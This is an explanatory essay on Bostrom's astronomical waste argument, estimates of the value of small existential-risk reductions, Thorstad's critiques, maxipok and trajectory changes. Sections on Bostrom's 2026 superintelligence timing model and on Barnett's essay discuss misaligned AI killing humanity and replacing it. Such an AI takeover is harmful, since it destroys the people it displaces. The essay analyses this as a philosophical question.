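# Nick Bostrom's astronomical waste argument and the value of tiny reductions in existential risk

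## The 2003 paper: why safety outweighs speed

*Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concludes that a utilitarian should care more about making technological progress safe than about making it fast. Its argument concerns how much weight the far future should have in present decisions. If humanity's descendants settle other star systems, the people still to come could outnumber those now alive trillions of times over, and anything that prevents that future would prevent nearly all the good lives there could ever be. In a second paper, in 2013, Bostrom gave further estimates of the number of future lives.

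Suppose a village of 1,000 people has a 10% chance of a flood that would kill everyone. The village can afford either a levee, which would cut that chance to 8%, or a clinic, which would certainly save 15 lives. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The levee lowers the chance of 1,000 deaths by two percentage points, so in expectation it saves 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 lives, five more than the clinic. Opportunity cost is the value of the best option one passes up, so the opportunity cost of building the clinic is 20 expected lives.

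Total utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing, counting possible future people as much as present ones. On that view the levee is worth far more than 20 lives. If the villagers would otherwise have 50,000 descendants with good lives, the levee preserves another 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 lives in expectation. An existential risk is the same kind of threat to the whole species. It is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. The second case includes futures in which intelligent life survives but never achieves more than a tiny fraction of what it could have.

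### Counting the lives

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and nobody can recover the energy afterwards. Bostrom uses "astronomical waste" to mean the good lives that go unlived while cosmic resources are unused. Later writers often use the term to mean the loss from never using those resources at all.

To put a number on the waste, Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and credits it with about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. His larger count supposes that an advanced civilisation would run human minds as computer simulations. He assumes that a planet-sized computer could draw 10⁴² operations per second from one star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run this many minds at once:

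10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so the loss is about 10²⁹ lives per second.

This figure depends on a good deal of engineering that nobody has done, including molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom), and on the philosophical claim that a simulated brain would have experiences like ours. Bostrom nonetheless considers it conservative, because he counts only mechanisms that engineers have at least sketched. He sets aside Milan Ćirković's estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, which assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost energy.

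The smaller estimate excludes simulated minds. Bostrom supposes that about 10¹⁰ biological humans, slightly more than the Earth's present population, could live around an average star. That gives 10²³ people at once and a loss of over 10¹³ lives per second. People would still have to reach those stars and find or build living space for ten billion around each. The two totals differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom's argument depends only on both being huge. He limits his estimates to the supercluster because a larger region is more likely to include parts that another civilisation would settle first.

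### From speed to safety

On these numbers, it seems that a utilitarian should push for the fastest possible growth in technology and in the economy that supports it. Settling the supercluster a single second sooner would add 10¹³ lives on the cautious estimate and 10²⁹ on the other, far more than any ordinary charity could save.

After making the case for speed, Bostrom argues that safety matters more, because a delay wastes only the time it lasts, while an existential catastrophe destroys everything that would have come after it. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas the delays people can realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

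Bostrom estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling the universe, but he doesn't show the calculation. If the galaxies remain usable for one billion years and a settled universe produces value at a steady rate, one more percentage point of survival probability is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years of value. A delay of 10 million years loses the same amount. The true figure is higher because galaxies last for several billion years and because a delay loses value only if humanity survives. With even odds of survival, each year of delay loses half a year of value in expectation, so the percentage point is worth a delay of almost 20 million years.

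The choice between speed and safety depends on the ratio of a decade to a billion years, not on the enormous life counts. The counts multiply the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe equally, so they cancel, and the result would be the same if the settled universe held only a thousand people. They do matter when someone compares existential risk with a different kind of benefit, such as curing a disease today.

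The arithmetic also qualifies Bostrom's claim that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual colonisation outweighs any effect on its timing. A ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of a billion-year future, so a precaution that delays colonisation by ten years has to lower the risk by more than that to be worthwhile. This threshold is very low, but a precaution that does nothing fails to meet it, and one that raises the risk is disastrous by the same reasoning.

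Bostrom therefore replaces the total utilitarian instruction to maximise expected utility with a simpler one, to minimise existential risk. This maxim is close to his rule of thumb maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

### What the argument assumes about value

The conclusion requires that future lives be worth living. Bostrom considers this a weak assumption, since most people think that typical lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation capable of interstellar travel could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. It is plausible that such a civilisation could do this, but whether it would is a question about politics and values that he does not address in the 2003 paper.

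He also assumes that value is aggregative, meaning that one person's happiness counts for no less because many other happy people exist, and that a good counts the same whenever it occurs. His argument works whether a good life is measured by pleasure, satisfied desires, friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty. Value also need not be entirely aggregative. Someone who values diversity, and thinks each additional billion people adds less of it, reaches a similar result as long as a significant part of the good keeps growing with the number of people.

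Bostrom says that the conclusion can also tolerate some time discounting (counting a good for less the later it comes). But he says this while arguing that delay loses a great deal of value, before he turns to risk, and the comparison of speed with safety is very sensitive to discounting. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless stream of future value is worth only about 100 times its first year. One percentage point of safety is then worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years. His ranking of safety above speed is secure only if the rate is tiny or falls towards zero over time.

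### People who are alive now

The last part of the 2003 paper drops total utilitarianism and considers a person-affecting view. On this view, our duties are to people who exist or will exist anyway, so creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. Bostrom explains that this removes most of the future from the calculation, because almost any large-scale act changes which sperm meets which egg, and so which people come to exist. The act therefore makes hardly any particular future person better or worse off.

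Sudden extinction would still cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, the world's population at the time. Bostrom considers that about as important as poverty, hunger and disease, which is very important but not enough to override all other concerns. But he adds that some people now alive might survive to enjoy the settled universe, if medical advances halt ageing soon enough. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%, and if extra centuries of life do not lose their value as they accumulate, even a 1% chance of such a long life has enormous expected value.

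People alive today will benefit from the species' survival only if they survive too, and they are ageing. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk that they die in a catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age while everyone waits for safer technology. The total utilitarian does not face this trade-off and should always choose safety.

Bostrom later worked out the person-affecting side in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks when humanity should launch superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). He counts only the interests of existing people and only "mundane" considerations, those that most educated people would not find outlandish, so he leaves out aliens, infinite universes and the moral status of digital minds. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

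His simplest model offers one choice, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

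which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The assumed medical progress is responsible for most of that startling number. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying the technology while research makes it safer. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for existing people is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 5%, no delay is best.

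In the model, one in forty living people dies each year, and each misses the 1,400 years of life that a successful launch would have brought. When the risk is already low, waiting a year reduces life expectancy about as much as adding 2.4 percentage points of extinction risk. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a delay of roughly five months, compared with over 10 million years for the total utilitarian in the 2003 paper.

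Five months is probably too short even on Bostrom's premises. A death rate of one in forty means 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. The figures differ because he gives everyone the same constant risk of death, although about half the world's population is in its early thirties or younger. At the actual death rate, a percentage point of risk reduction would justify a delay closer to a year and a half. That matters for anyone deciding how long to pause, but it hardly narrows the gap between the two moral views.

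In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom does not retract the 2003 paper's conclusion. He cites that paper in a footnote for the result that very long delays can in theory be best from an impersonal perspective, which includes all possible future generations. He leaves an analysis from that perspective for future work, and says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. According to a note at the top of the forum version, the impersonal analysis was part of the original plan but "might never get done".

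In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice to consider only existing people, calling it "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone protests that the recommendations are reckless, Bostrom can answer that they are only what one moral view implies. Häggström, a mathematical statistician who ranks Bostrom among the main influences on his own thinking about AI, holds Bostrom responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones to a future that misaligned AI might cut off. He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

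This criticism has little force against the mathematics, and philosophers often work out one moral view at a time. Bostrom also announces the restriction in his subtitle and abstract. Still, in 2003 he gave both answers in one short paper, where any reader could see that they conflicted. In 2026 he puts the other answer in a footnote, while his closing slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (move fast towards the capability, then perhaps pause before full deployment), sounds like advice for everyone. Häggström also makes a deeper point: many living people, himself included, care about future generations, so an account of what is good for existing people that measures only the length and quality of their own lives leaves out something they want.

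### Would a takeover by AI count as astronomical waste?

Bostrom sets the long-run argument aside in 2026, while Matthew Barnett, in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), denies that it applies. Barnett argues against longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should be a leading consideration in moral decisions. He doubts that anyone can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, and notes that nobody would accept a devastating war because of such a forecast.

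Barnett's main objection is that AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably still be running and could build a civilisation and spread through space themselves, whereas an asteroid that sterilised the Earth would leave nobody to settle the galaxies. He calls the AI case a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for eight billion people, but there could still be a civilisation in the future, so in his view the loss should be compared with the billions of people AI might save. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in the meantime.

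Barnett reads the 2003 argument too narrowly. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes the drastic curtailment of potential, and successors that felt nothing, or that used the galaxies for worthless ends, would curtail it just as extinction by an asteroid would. Barnett replies that there is no reason to think only biological brains can be conscious, and Bostrom can hardly disagree, since the 10³⁸ lives he counts are minds in computers. This shows that artificial minds could have good lives, but the systems that killed humanity might still neither have such lives nor create them.

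The best reply came from Denkenberger, a commenter on Barnett's essay, who argued that the stakes could be as small as eight billion lives only if a future under AI and a future under human control were equal in value to within one part in a billion or far less. Barnett answered that this assumes preventing a takeover now prevents it forever. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, prevention only extends their control for a period that is brief by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that eventual loss of control is likely, but pointed out that Barnett's argument requires it to be certain. Even if its probability is 99.9999999%, the remaining one-in-a-billion chance, multiplied by 10²³ lives, gives 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the present population, provided that the future under human control is much better.

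Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, raised a case that Barnett's distinction does not cover. People might use AI to make a biological weapon that wipes out humanity before machines can keep their own power stations running, leaving nothing to replace us.

Denkenberger's reply answers Barnett, but it needs more support than the 2003 case for safety over speed, which needed only the ratio of a decade to a billion years. The reply multiplies a one-in-a-billion chance by an immense number of lives, so it requires grounds for thinking that the chance is one in a billion and not a million times smaller.

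## The 2013 calculation: what a millionth of a percentage point is worth

In his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom also multiplies a tiny probability by an immense number of lives. He uses this method to estimate the value of a very small reduction in existential risk, then compares it with saving people today.

Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. If only the deaths count, they are right. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more. Parfit nonetheless thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is a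 few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so the survivors of the first war could have almost all of human history ahead of them.

Bostrom concludes that most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. The comparison depends on the surviving 1% recovering. If they never rebuilt an advanced civilisation, he would count the war they survived as an existential catastrophe too.

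### Three estimates and two sums

In his lowest estimate, Bostrom assumes that humanity stays on Earth. A population of a billion lasting a billion years would live 10¹⁸ years in total, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each.

His middle estimate adds space settlement by biological humans. He takes the part of the universe that people could reach, given that its expansion is accelerating, and supposes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. The total is 10³⁴ life-years. He grants that these last assumptions are debatable, but the total would still be enormous if they were off by a few factors of ten.

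The highest estimate replaces bodies with computer simulations of human minds. It uses the same computing speeds as the 2003 paper, but it totals all the lives in the reachable universe over the five billion years that an average star lasts, where the earlier paper counted the loss from each century of delay in one supercluster. The result is 10⁵⁴ life-years, or 10⁵² lives. (Bostrom equates this with 10⁷¹ computer operations, which leaves out the 30 million seconds in a year. The figure should be over 10⁷⁸.)

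He then asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one chance in 100 million. On the lowest estimate the gain is

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸

or 100 million lives. The other estimates give far more:

| Future | Life-years | Lives of 100 years | Expected lives gained from a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ |
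| Humans across the reachable universe | 10³⁴ | 10³² | 10²⁴ |
| Simulated minds | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ |

Bostrom makes a bolder claim with the highest estimate. He gives it only a 1% chance of being correct, which leaves 10⁵⁰ expected lives, and considers reducing existential risk by just one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. Multiplying the two gives 10³⁰ lives. But the published paper puts the value at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰ lives and understates his result by a factor of ten billion.

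Readers noticed this in a forum thread, *help me understand this expected value calculation*. One wondered whether Bostrom was using the old British billion, which is a million million. The two figures would still disagree, because the product would then be 10²⁴ lives and the wording would mean 10²⁶. The mistake does not change the direction of the argument, since even 10²⁰ lives is more than ten billion times the present population. Still, it is a little worrying that an error of ten orders of magnitude could get into print without making the conclusion look any more or less odd.

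The bold claim also holds with a much lower estimate of the number of future lives. In *How many lives does the future hold*, Toby Newberry considers four scenarios, from staying on Earth to expanding as far as physics allows, and estimates about 10³⁰ expected lives. Reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ is then worth ten billion lives.

### "One might consequently argue"

Bostrom states the general conclusion cautiously. He writes that "one might consequently argue" that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has more expected value than any ordinary good provided with certainty, such as saving a billion lives. He adds in a footnote that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems.

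His Earth-only estimate doesn't support a claim that sweeping. On that estimate, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives, so the reduction would have to be ten times larger to be worth a billion. The claim about "even the tiniest" reduction holds only if people settle space or live as software.

Bostrom adds that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk than through the lives themselves. A billion more people would work, vote, have children and invent things, and some of this would make a catastrophe more or less likely. On the Earth-only estimate, a change of one in ten million in the total risk matters as much as the billion lives. It would be surprising if so many people changed the risk by less than that.

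But this is a claim about the size of the effect, which Bostrom says could be positive or negative. Someone who has no idea whether the billion survivors would raise or lower the risk should put the expected indirect effect at about zero, and so decide based on the direct benefit after all.

### From potential lives to expected lives

The 10¹⁶ lives on Earth are potential lives. They will all exist only if humanity survives every other danger for a billion years, as well as the one averted today. Bostrom acknowledges later in the paper that valuing a reduction in risk requires estimating the chance that humanity will ruin its prospects afterwards, but he does not include that estimate in his calculation.

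The philosopher David Thorstad examined what happens when one does, first in a working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), and then in *High risk, low reward* (2023). His simplest model, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, gives every century the same value *v* and the same existential risk *r*. Let *d* be the chance of making the difference, meaning the amount by which an act lowers this century's risk. If humanity survives this century it gains *v*, then (1 − *r*)*v* in expectation from the next century, (1 − *r*)²*v* from the one after, and so on. This series adds up to *v*/*r*, so the act is worth

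*d* × *v* ÷ *r*

Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put existential risk this century at 10–20%. At 20%, humanity can expect only five centuries' worth of value if it survives this one, whereas his sum assumes ten million centuries. A billion people who each live for a century make *v* equal to 10⁹ lives, so a reduction of 10⁻⁸ gains

10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50

That is 50 lives, where Bostrom has 100 million.

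Counterintuitively, the formula makes safety work worth less in a more dangerous world. The same reduction in risk gains 5,000 lives if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 50 if it is 20%. If humanity escapes one danger in a very dangerous world, it will probably soon die of another. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth only one century of human life, or a billion lives, which is a large but not astronomical gain.

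In the simple model, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is worth a tenth of the present century. Thorstad also tries several more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the cut is worth half a century. If value grows with the cube of that number, as it might if settlers spread through space in all directions at a steady speed, the cut is worth about 60 centuries. Lowering the risk by a tenth in every century from now on is worth just five-ninths of a century if each century has the same value.

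### The time of perils

All of these results assume that the danger never passes. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Suppose someone gives 1% credence (degree of belief) to the idea that humanity, if it gets through this century, will face almost no risk afterwards. The expected gain from the same small reduction is then

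10⁻⁸ × 0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10⁶

or a million lives. This is a hundredth of Bostrom's figure and 20,000 times the figure from the constant-risk model.

For humanity to have a good chance of lasting ten million centuries, "almost no risk" has to mean a risk below about one in ten million per century. The risk must also fall that low soon. If it stays at 20% for ten centuries in all, the chance of surviving the nine after this one is 13%, and the million lives shrink to about 130,000. If it stays at 20% for fifty centuries, fewer than 20 lives remain.

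Bostrom gives three reasons for expecting low risk once humanity has developed all the main technologies and put them to good use. Once people had built many self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster on a single planet could kill everyone. Few dangerous technologies would be left to discover. And the civilisation would have superintelligent advice to help it foresee threats and plan against them.

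Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power, and future technologies will probably be more powerful still. So anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why humanity will learn to control these technologies. He finds three explanations in the literature and thinks each is too weak.

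Some writers, including the astronomer Carl Sagan and Ord, hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they don't explain how wisdom would make the risk many times smaller. The hypothesis needs a far larger change than the world would get by uniting politically and weighing the danger to everyone. A country with 5% of the world's population already has reason to protect those people, so a world government would have only twenty times as many to protect. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the factor is below seven.

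Leopold Aschenbrenner offered an economic explanation in 2020. He argued that people in richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad regards this as one of the better arguments. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the pessimists worry mainly about technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since people who learned to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, although each country would prefer to let others pay for global safety.

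Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes at one in ten thousand over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that an AI system able to take over the Earth would be stopped by "a few stubborn Martian colonists". The distances between stars might protect people better, but they will not spread that far for many millennia.

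In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This leaves a large gap, since many who expect lasting safety think AI will provide it. The forum entry *Duration of the time of perils* lists reasons Carl Shulman gave in 2022 for expecting this. He argues that AI with the right goals could block threats from AI with the wrong ones, and that the same AI could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

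*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum post, points out that some dangers come only once. Humanity faces the risk of an asteroid strike every century, but if it survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, it may not have to do so again. The author puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

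That exchange shows how little evidence there is for any particular number, but the number does not have to be large. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the hypothesis adds more than the constant-risk model's 50 lives as long as one's credence in it is above about one in two million. Thorstad describes the arguments for the hypothesis as inconclusive, which is a poor reason to be almost certain that it is false.

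A similar dispute arose in the forum discussion of Thorstad's 2022 paper. One commenter argued that existential risk must have been low for most of human history, so a permanent jump to a high level would be just as surprising as a temporary one. Another replied that risk might also oscillate or drift, which would often keep it high for a long time. The first commenter accepted much of this but still saw no grounds for odds of 100,000 to one against lasting safety.

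### Other alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that the reduction of 10⁻⁸ in Bostrom's Earth-only calculation sounds tiny but is enormous. The reduction applies to cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the next billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than the usual estimates for this century.

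Ord answered in a forum discussion of the paper that the act Bostrom is evaluating does not have to produce this fall in risk, and that there only has to be some chance that it will happen for other reasons. He argued that such low levels are possible because the nautilus, a shelled sea animal, has survived for about 500 million years. He suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of reaching them would be enough for Bostrom's calculation to work, and said that his own estimate was much higher.

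Ord is right about what the act has to achieve, but one in a million is too low for the calculation he is defending. At those odds, 10¹⁶ potential lives become 10¹⁰ expected lives, so a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk gains 100 lives, hardly more than Thorstad's 50. Bostrom's conclusion holds at such odds only if the future includes space settlement. The nautilus is also weak evidence about how long a species that builds weapons will last.

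Thorstad's second objection is that writers ignore background risk, the danger from every source other than the one they hope to reduce. He cites a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its existing level. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Their most favourable model gave a cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. Thorstad recalculates this cost as $50 to $200 if total existential risk is 20% per century, and $250 to $1,000 if the spending also helps only in this century. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

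Ord saw little difference between this objection and the one about cumulative risk. He noted that a one-in-400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would by itself give humanity an expected future of over a million years. He thought a better criticism would question expected value itself, because so much of it comes from very unlikely outcomes.

The third alleged mistake is the assumption, made by Bostrom and others, that there will be about as many people as the available resources can support. Birth rates have fallen as countries have grown richer, and Thorstad says that standard demographic models give a significant chance of a population well below one billion. In a forum thread about his criticisms, one reply was that people might deliberately create vast numbers of digital minds. Another was that low fertility will not last, because groups that have more children will make up a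 growing share of the population.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) wrote a full rejoinder, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, which also circulated as *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, avoids the others until risk is that low. Together, these divide the value of safety work by 100. If there is also only a 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe with happy minds, the value is divided by another 100. The combined factor of 10,000 is a small correction to a number like 10⁵².

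They matter much more on Earth, where the hundredfold discount for later risk already reduces 100 million lives to a million. The rejoinder therefore supports Bostrom's conclusion by replacing his most cautious estimate with his most speculative one.

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that even a short future could be enormously valuable, because an advanced civilisation could do so much good in it. This is a better answer to the constant-risk model. Suppose that after ten centuries each century becomes a billion times as valuable as the present one, while the risk stays at 20%. The 50 lives then become about five billion. Value rises much more slowly in most of Thorstad's growth models. He also considers exponential growth, which can be this fast, but he finds it implausible that it would continue indefinitely, whereas in this example growth stops after ten centuries.

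### Preventing a catastrophe or postponing it

Another objection, from a commenter in the thread about Thorstad's criticisms, is that lowering the risk of extinction in the near future may mostly delay extinction slightly. The figure of a million lives assumes that averting a catastrophe leaves humanity with a 1% chance of lasting safety, but some precautions might only postpone the same disaster. If an act has a 10⁻⁸ chance of postponing extinction by one year, and eight billion people are alive, it gains 80 years of life in expectation, or about one lifetime.

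The value of a millionth of a percentage point depends on which catastrophe an act prevents and what happens next. It is also hard to judge without knowing what the reduction would cost, which Bostrom's calculation does not include. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, the 100 million lives in Bostrom's calculation would justify spending $500 billion on the reduction, a million lives would justify $5 billion, and 50 lives would justify $250,000.

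## The maxipok rule and what it assumes

To value even one precaution, someone has to estimate how much it lowers the risk, how long humanity would then last and how many people would be alive. Bostrom's shortcut is the maxipok rule. In the 2013 paper, he advises anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole to "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

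Bostrom (2002) proposed the rule in nearly the same words in *Existential Risks*, before he published his estimates of astronomical waste. He argued for it on the grounds that an existential disaster would be enormously bad and that its probability was substantial. He thought it would be misguided to put that probability below 25%. He also described maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one that aims for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one. The phrase is missing from the 2013 version, but it is accurate, because the rule gives no weight to turning an OK future into a wonderful one. Most of the later criticism concerns this feature.

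### What counts as an OK outcome

The 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes, all defined in relation to technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Extinction counts as premature if it comes before that point.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
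- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that forfeits most of the possible value for good, as when machines without consciousness inherit a rich world and nobody is left to enjoy it.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events permanently destroy them.

Every future that avoids existential catastrophe counts as OK. This test is stricter than the one in Bostrom's 2003 paper, which was to maximise the probability of eventual colonisation, because a civilisation could colonise space and still waste its potential. But the range of acceptable futures is still very wide. Even extinction could be OK if physical limits ended humanity's history after it had achieved a reasonably large part of its potential. Bostrom gives no figure for "reasonably large". If the threshold were 10%, a future with 11% of the possible value would be just as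 OK as one with all of it.

### Why Bostrom rejects maximin

Maxipok sounds like maximin, the principle of choosing the act with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejects maximin because no act can remove existential risk completely. For example, it is a remote physical possibility that empty space in a distant galaxy dropped into a lower energy state a billion years ago and that the change has been spreading outwards since, destroying everything it reaches. It could arrive at any moment.

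Whatever people do, the worst case is that everyone dies almost at once. Suppose a village has to choose between building a levee and holding a feast. If the world ends tomorrow, the levee is useless, but the villagers can still enjoy the feast, so a villager who follows maximin chooses the feast. Bostrom notes that by the same logic all of humanity should start partying. Maxipok avoids this result because it considers how likely each outcome is, and the levee makes survival more likely.

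### The limits Bostrom sets

Bostrom calls maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He intends it for impersonal altruism, so it doesn't cover questions such as whether to keep a promise or look after a sick parent. Its purpose is to set priorities, because altruism is scarce and he thinks people waste too much of it on projects that feel good and achieve little.

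Bostrom also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition. One might prevent a worse one that was otherwise certain. In that case no OK outcome is available, and maxipok gives no guidance.

### When a probability can stand in for expected value

Near the end of the 2013 paper Bostrom makes a stronger claim, that "given certain assumptions" the right decision is simply the one that follows maxipok. He doesn't list the assumptions there, but the main one is easy to find. Suppose every possible future is worth either nothing or a fixed amount *V*, and let *P* be the probability of a good one. The expected value is then

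*P* × *V* + (1 − *P*) × 0 = *P* × *V*

Since *V* is the same whatever anyone does, the act that gives the highest probability also gives the highest expected value.

Following maxipok can fail to maximize expected value if good futures differ in value. Suppose the probability of a good future, *P*, is 0.8, and the average value of such a future is *V*. A reform that makes every good future 5% better raises the expected value from 0.8*V* to 0.84*V*, while a precaution that raises *P* to 0.82 raises it only to 0.82*V*. Someone following maxipok would still choose the precaution.

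### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

In *A Proposed Adjustment to the Astronomical Waste Argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead argues that people can permanently change the course of the future without causing or preventing an existential catastrophe. He calls such shifts trajectory changes and contrasts them with speeding things up. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so a little later. But the US Constitution could easily have been different, and it became hard to change once it was in force.

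Bostrom's large numbers apply to trajectory changes too. Making each of the 10¹⁶ lives in his Earth-only estimate better by one part in 100 million is worth as much as lowering existential risk by one part in 100 million. The size of the future therefore gives no special reason to work on existential risk.

Beckstead agrees that extinction would be far worse than slightly poorer social norms. But which problem is better to work on also depends on how many people are already working on it and how much more they could achieve. He thinks this gives some support to broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political institutions, although nobody can predict exactly which lasting changes they would bring.

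Bostrom replied, in a response Beckstead published with the essay, that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until all that remains is "do what is best". He added that many trajectory changes are already existential catastrophes, because the term includes getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state. Maxipok also doesn't favour direct methods, such as asteroid defence, over indirect ones.

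He conceded, however, that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures range continuously from very good to very bad. He gave two reasons to expect a sharper division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. Beckstead answered that ranking existential risk above every other trajectory change would require high confidence in this convergence.

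Bostrom also allowed that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome just as gradually. In his 2013 paper, he similarly wrote that a temporary dip in welfare might be well worth accepting for "a slightly more efficient" use of humanity's potential in the long run. Because a slight gain in efficiency does not avert a catastrophe, maxipok leaves out something that Bostrom himself values.

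### Existential impact and trajectory impact

William MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, develop the objection with a formula. They compare an act with a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money. Let *P*₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and *K*₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. *P*₁ and *K*₁ are the same quantities after the act. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the act gains

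(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The part before the plus sign, the existential impact, is the change in the probability of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by what the future would otherwise have been worth. The part after it, the trajectory impact, is the change in the value of a future without catastrophe multiplied by the probability of reaching one.

Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. The baseline risk is 1% this century. A strong world government would reduce it to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without this government is worth 1, the formula gives

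(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

The government lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. Someone following maxipok would set it up anyway, because the probability of avoiding catastrophe rises from 99% to 100%. If the baseline risk were above 5%, the government would have the higher expected value.

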